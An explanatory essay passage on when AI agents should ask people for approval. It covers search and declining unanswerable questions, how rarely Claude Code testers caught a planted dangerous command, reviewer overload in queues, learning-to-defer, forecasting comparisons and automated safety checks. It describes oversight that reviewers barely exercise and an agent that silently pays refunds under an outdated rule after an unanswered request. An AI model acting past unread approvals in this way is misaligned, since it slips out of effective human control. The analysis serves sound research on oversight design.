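Search made the models better at answering but worse at declining to answer, and it doubled the average cost per correct reply from 382 to 765. The extra cost is the more general problem, because much of the drop in declining came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. Its rate fell to 27.5%, by far the lowest of the nine, while the average for the other eight fell only about 2.5 percentage points, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

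When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models declined only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when every one indicated that there was no answer. Documents indicating that there is no answer are rare, since people seldom write a web page to say that something is unknown.

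Replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 barely changed the models' accuracy on answerable questions (71.4% against 71.1%), so few of those questions can have depended on recent facts. The results above therefore don't show that a model with outdated training should search less. But a model also searches when no document could help, as with the manager's unwritten refund rule, and may then answer from a page about the old rule.

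### How carefully people check

The value of a request depends on whether the person who receives it reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were safe. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because people who click through requests quickly see more of them,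 and so make up more of the later group. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects.

Suppose a reviewer catches a share r of dangerous actions, and an action has a probability d of being dangerous. Ignoring any safe actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, asking prevents an average loss of d · r · L and costs c, so it is worthwhile when

d > c / (rL).

With the earlier values of 100 for L and 5 for c, a reviewer who catches every dangerous action is worth asking when the chance of danger is above 5%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, the chance must be above about 37%. If the reviewer catches 5%, asking has no net benefit even when the action is certain to be dangerous.

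Many users have stopped answering such requests. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

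These experienced users still paid attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In almost a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. The agent probably should have asked in some of these cases, though the study doesn't show how many.

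People also take some questions more seriously than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Plans concern what users want, which users know, and they come up far less often than requests to run a command. This suggests that a few questions about goals and rules would get better answers than many requests to approve individual steps.

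### When requests outrun the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receives 40. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to reply as

W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can answer per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 40 requests an hour, the average is 1/20 of an hour, or three minutes. At 55 it is 12 minutes, and at 59 it is an hour. A reviewer who looks comfortably busy therefore has little room for an increase.

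Suppose a structural break triples the requests to 120 an hour. The reviewer still answers 60, so the queue grows by 60 every hour. After three hours, 180 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait three hours. Even if requests then return to 40 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes nine hours to clear. Waymo's remote assistants faced the same kind of surge during the San Francisco blackout.

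The reviewer could keep up by spending 30 seconds on each request instead of a minute, but would probably make more mistakes. A break can therefore make a model ask for help more often just when the reviewer's answers are less reliable.

A company might want the surge anyway, because the new questions are probably the most important. But the queue isn't sorted by importance. If 80 of the 120 requests come from the break and 40 are routine, a reviewer who answers them in order of arrival will spend a third of the time on routine requests while urgent ones wait.

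### Whether the person knows better

An expert's reliability can vary over the day, even without time pressure. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method accounts for such changes by recording, after each handover, whether the expert was right. A recurrent network then uses that record and the next case to decide whether to hand that case over.

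The researchers tested the method on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and abusive tweets, with simulated experts. In the picture test, each expert's accuracy matched that of one of three real annotators over a session. The new system was right 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of the time with the three experts, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for an ordinary learning-to-defer system. It handed over fewer pictures when an expert's accuracy dropped. It also did better with the annotators' real answers, although for one of the three the improvement was too small to be sure of with only 200 answers.

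Most of the improvement came from learning each expert's usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about whether the expert had been right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added only 0.58 points in the deepest drop tested for the first annotator.

The method also assumes that the right answers stay the same while the expert changes. After a structural break, the right answers may change while the expert stays the same. If the refund company scored its manager's decisions against last year's answers, every correct use of the new rule would count as a mistake. The system would rate the manager as newly unreliable and stop asking, which would leave it with little feedback to correct that rating. The paper suggests occasionally handing over a case just to check, which fits the earlier conclusion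 that an agent must keep asking at some steady rate.

Forecasting tournaments provide direct evidence on whether people understand new events better than models do. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would still appear about 94% of the time. However, the four best individual forecasters were all professionals, so the best human forecasters may still have an edge.

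Results on another test, ForecastBench, are similar but more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. That is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

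The tournaments give little reason to ask a person about a public event just because it is recent. But the bots could search the news, so their results don't show what a model knows from training alone. The bots were also given the questions, whereas agents often miss changes that nobody asks them about.

These results may also not hold in a structural break. Metaculus advised its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sound for an average question but bad just after a break. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers still need to learn how much AI forecasters' success declines on less conventional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

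A less accurate forecaster can still be worth asking. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a change that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. Its average squared error is 0.09. A colleague gives the same changes 100% and 50%, for a worse error of 0.125. But if the model moves its forecasts a quarter of the way towards the colleague's, to 77.5% and 35%, its error falls to 0.087. The colleague's forecasts help because they are 30 points higher than the model's for the change that happens and only 20 points higher for the one that doesn't.

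Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found the same effect with the roles reversed. They combined forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods with those of four language models that could not search. On 4,974 questions, the best model's squared error was 25% higher than the existing forecasts', but adding the models' forecasts lowered the existing forecasts' error by 3.4%. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the models' potential contribution fell by about half. If people are influenced in the same way, an agent should ask for a person's view before giving its own.

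### Facts, authority and responsibility

Those who favour asking think a comparison of accuracy leaves out much of what matters. People may know things that no document contains, such as the new refund rule, and even a very skilled forecaster could not make up for lacking that knowledge.

Improving the model would not remove two other reasons to ask a human, authority and accountability. If the company requires a manager to approve refunds above €50, an agent that correctly predicts the manager's decision 99% of the time still has no permission to pay. The company may also want a named person to answer for the decision if a customer complains or an auditor asks.

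But neither reason is much use if the person doesn't read the request. A manager who approves every refund without looking is formally responsible but hasn't made a decision. The argument from authority therefore supports asking about a few matters that the person will consider. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic similarly argues that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene. It also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use, although its automated checks caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

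### Ways to ask less often

Looking up public facts first can spare people many questions. Developers can limit wasted effort with simple instructions. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was an acceptable response, the average cost per correct reply fell from 733 to 555. The models declined 60% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50%, and lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on the answerable ones. It would also make sense to limit the agent to a few searches before it asks, since further searches soon stop helping.

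Batching works best when many requests have the same cause. If the 80 extra requests an hour in the queueing example all depend on whether the agent may still pay large refunds immediately, one question can replace them. The reviewer then has 41 requests an hour instead of 120, well within the limit of 60. But the agent has to recognise that the requests share a cause, and one hasty reply would affect 80 customers. A company that batches questions should have someone check the answer before the agent applies it widely.

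While waiting for an answer, an agent can also take a reversible step. It could approve the €80 refund but schedule the payment for the next day, which gives the manager time to stop it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for how people and agents work together, has the agent ask a short question with fixed options and follow a default if nobody answers in time. In its example, a customer has two orders but mentions cancelling only one.

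The choice of default matters most when the reviewer is overloaded. If the reviewer can answer only half of 120 requests, the agent will follow the default for the other half. If the default is to pay under the old rule, the agent will silently extrapolate after a short delay. Continuing to hold the payment would be safer, but customers would wait longer.

Software can also review routine actions and involve people only when it finds a problem. Claude Code's automatic mode does this by blocking actions that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so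 that they can't cause damage outside it but takes more work to maintain. Both methods are better at stopping dangerous actions than outdated ones. Paying a customer €80 is neither destructive nor unusual, so an automatic check would probably let it through.

When people can't answer every request for help, they should answer those with the largest expected loss first. A 10% chance of wrongly refunding €1,000 is an expected loss of €100, while a 50% chance of wrongly refunding €50 is an expected loss of €25. The €1,000 refund should be reviewed first, even though the model is much more confident that it is correct.

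This ranking still depends on the model's estimate of its own errors, and an outdated belief can make that estimate far too low. A fixed limit doesn't depend on the estimate. If the company had always required approval for refunds above €500, the agent would have asked about the largest payments whether or not it suspected a new rule. It would still have paid the €80 without asking, so the company would have to set the limit low enough to catch the losses it cared about but high enough that the manager would keep reading the requests.
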